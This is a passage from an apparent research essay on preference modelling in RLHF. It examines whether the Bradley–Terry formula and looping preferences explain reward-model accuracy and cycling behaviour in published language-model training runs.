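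Ye and colleagues suggest that the roughly 70% accuracy of practical reward models may be a sign that the Bradley–Terry formula is too simple, but noisy labels explain that figure at least as well, as the first section showed. Ye and colleagues also compared a Bradley–Terry reward model with a pairwise preference model trained on the same data. With an 8-billion-parameter base model, the pairwise model was much better on reasoning (94.8% against 87.8%) but about the same on difficult chat comparisons (65.2% against 65.0%). Looping preferences seem more likely in chat, where taste matters more, so the pairwise model's advantage on reasoning probably has another cause, perhaps that mistakes are easier to spot when two solutions are side by side.

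The Bradley–Terry formula can also be wrong when preferences don't form a loop. If A beats B 80% of the time and B beats C 80% of the time, the formula predicts that A beats C 94% of the time. If labellers chose A over C only 55% of the time, the prediction would be wrong, but A would still be best and a policy could settle on it. *Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data* (2024) makes the general point that preferences can have a cyclic component and still be transitive.

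Munos and colleagues publish the win rate between every pair of 14 policies, which allows a rough check for loops on real model outputs. Of the 364 possible trios, only two form a loop. In one, the RLHF policy beats the self-play policy, which beats one of the averaged policies, which beats the RLHF policy. No win rate in either loop exceeds 51.2%, so both could easily be noise. This is fairly good evidence against strong loops between whole policies under their judge, but averages over many prompts could still hide loops among the responses to a single prompt.

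### Looking for repeated returns

A cycle takes many rounds to establish. In the three-style example, a policy trained each round to beat its predecessor returns to A in round four and again in round seven. Under the pooled rule, it returns in rounds seven and 16. Most published runs end before the second return under either rule.

Among the longer runs, CharacterFlywheel is the closest candidate for a cycle. Its false refusal rate changed direction several times, but people kept changing the data and guidelines, so the reversals are weak evidence. Its early win rates also count against a preference loop, in which versions would keep beating their predecessors without gaining on a fixed opponent. Meta's early versions gained about as much on GPT-4o as the human comparisons of successive versions implied.

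The accuracy of Meta's reward models repeatedly returned to earlier values in a sawtooth pattern, but the policy itself may not have cycled. Gauthier and colleagues saw an oscillating path in a toy experiment whose policy generated no text. No trait was reported to return to earlier values more than once in the other language-model runs from 2025 and 2026 described in earlier sections. These runs are only a sample of the work from those years, and few had the same traits measured in every round.
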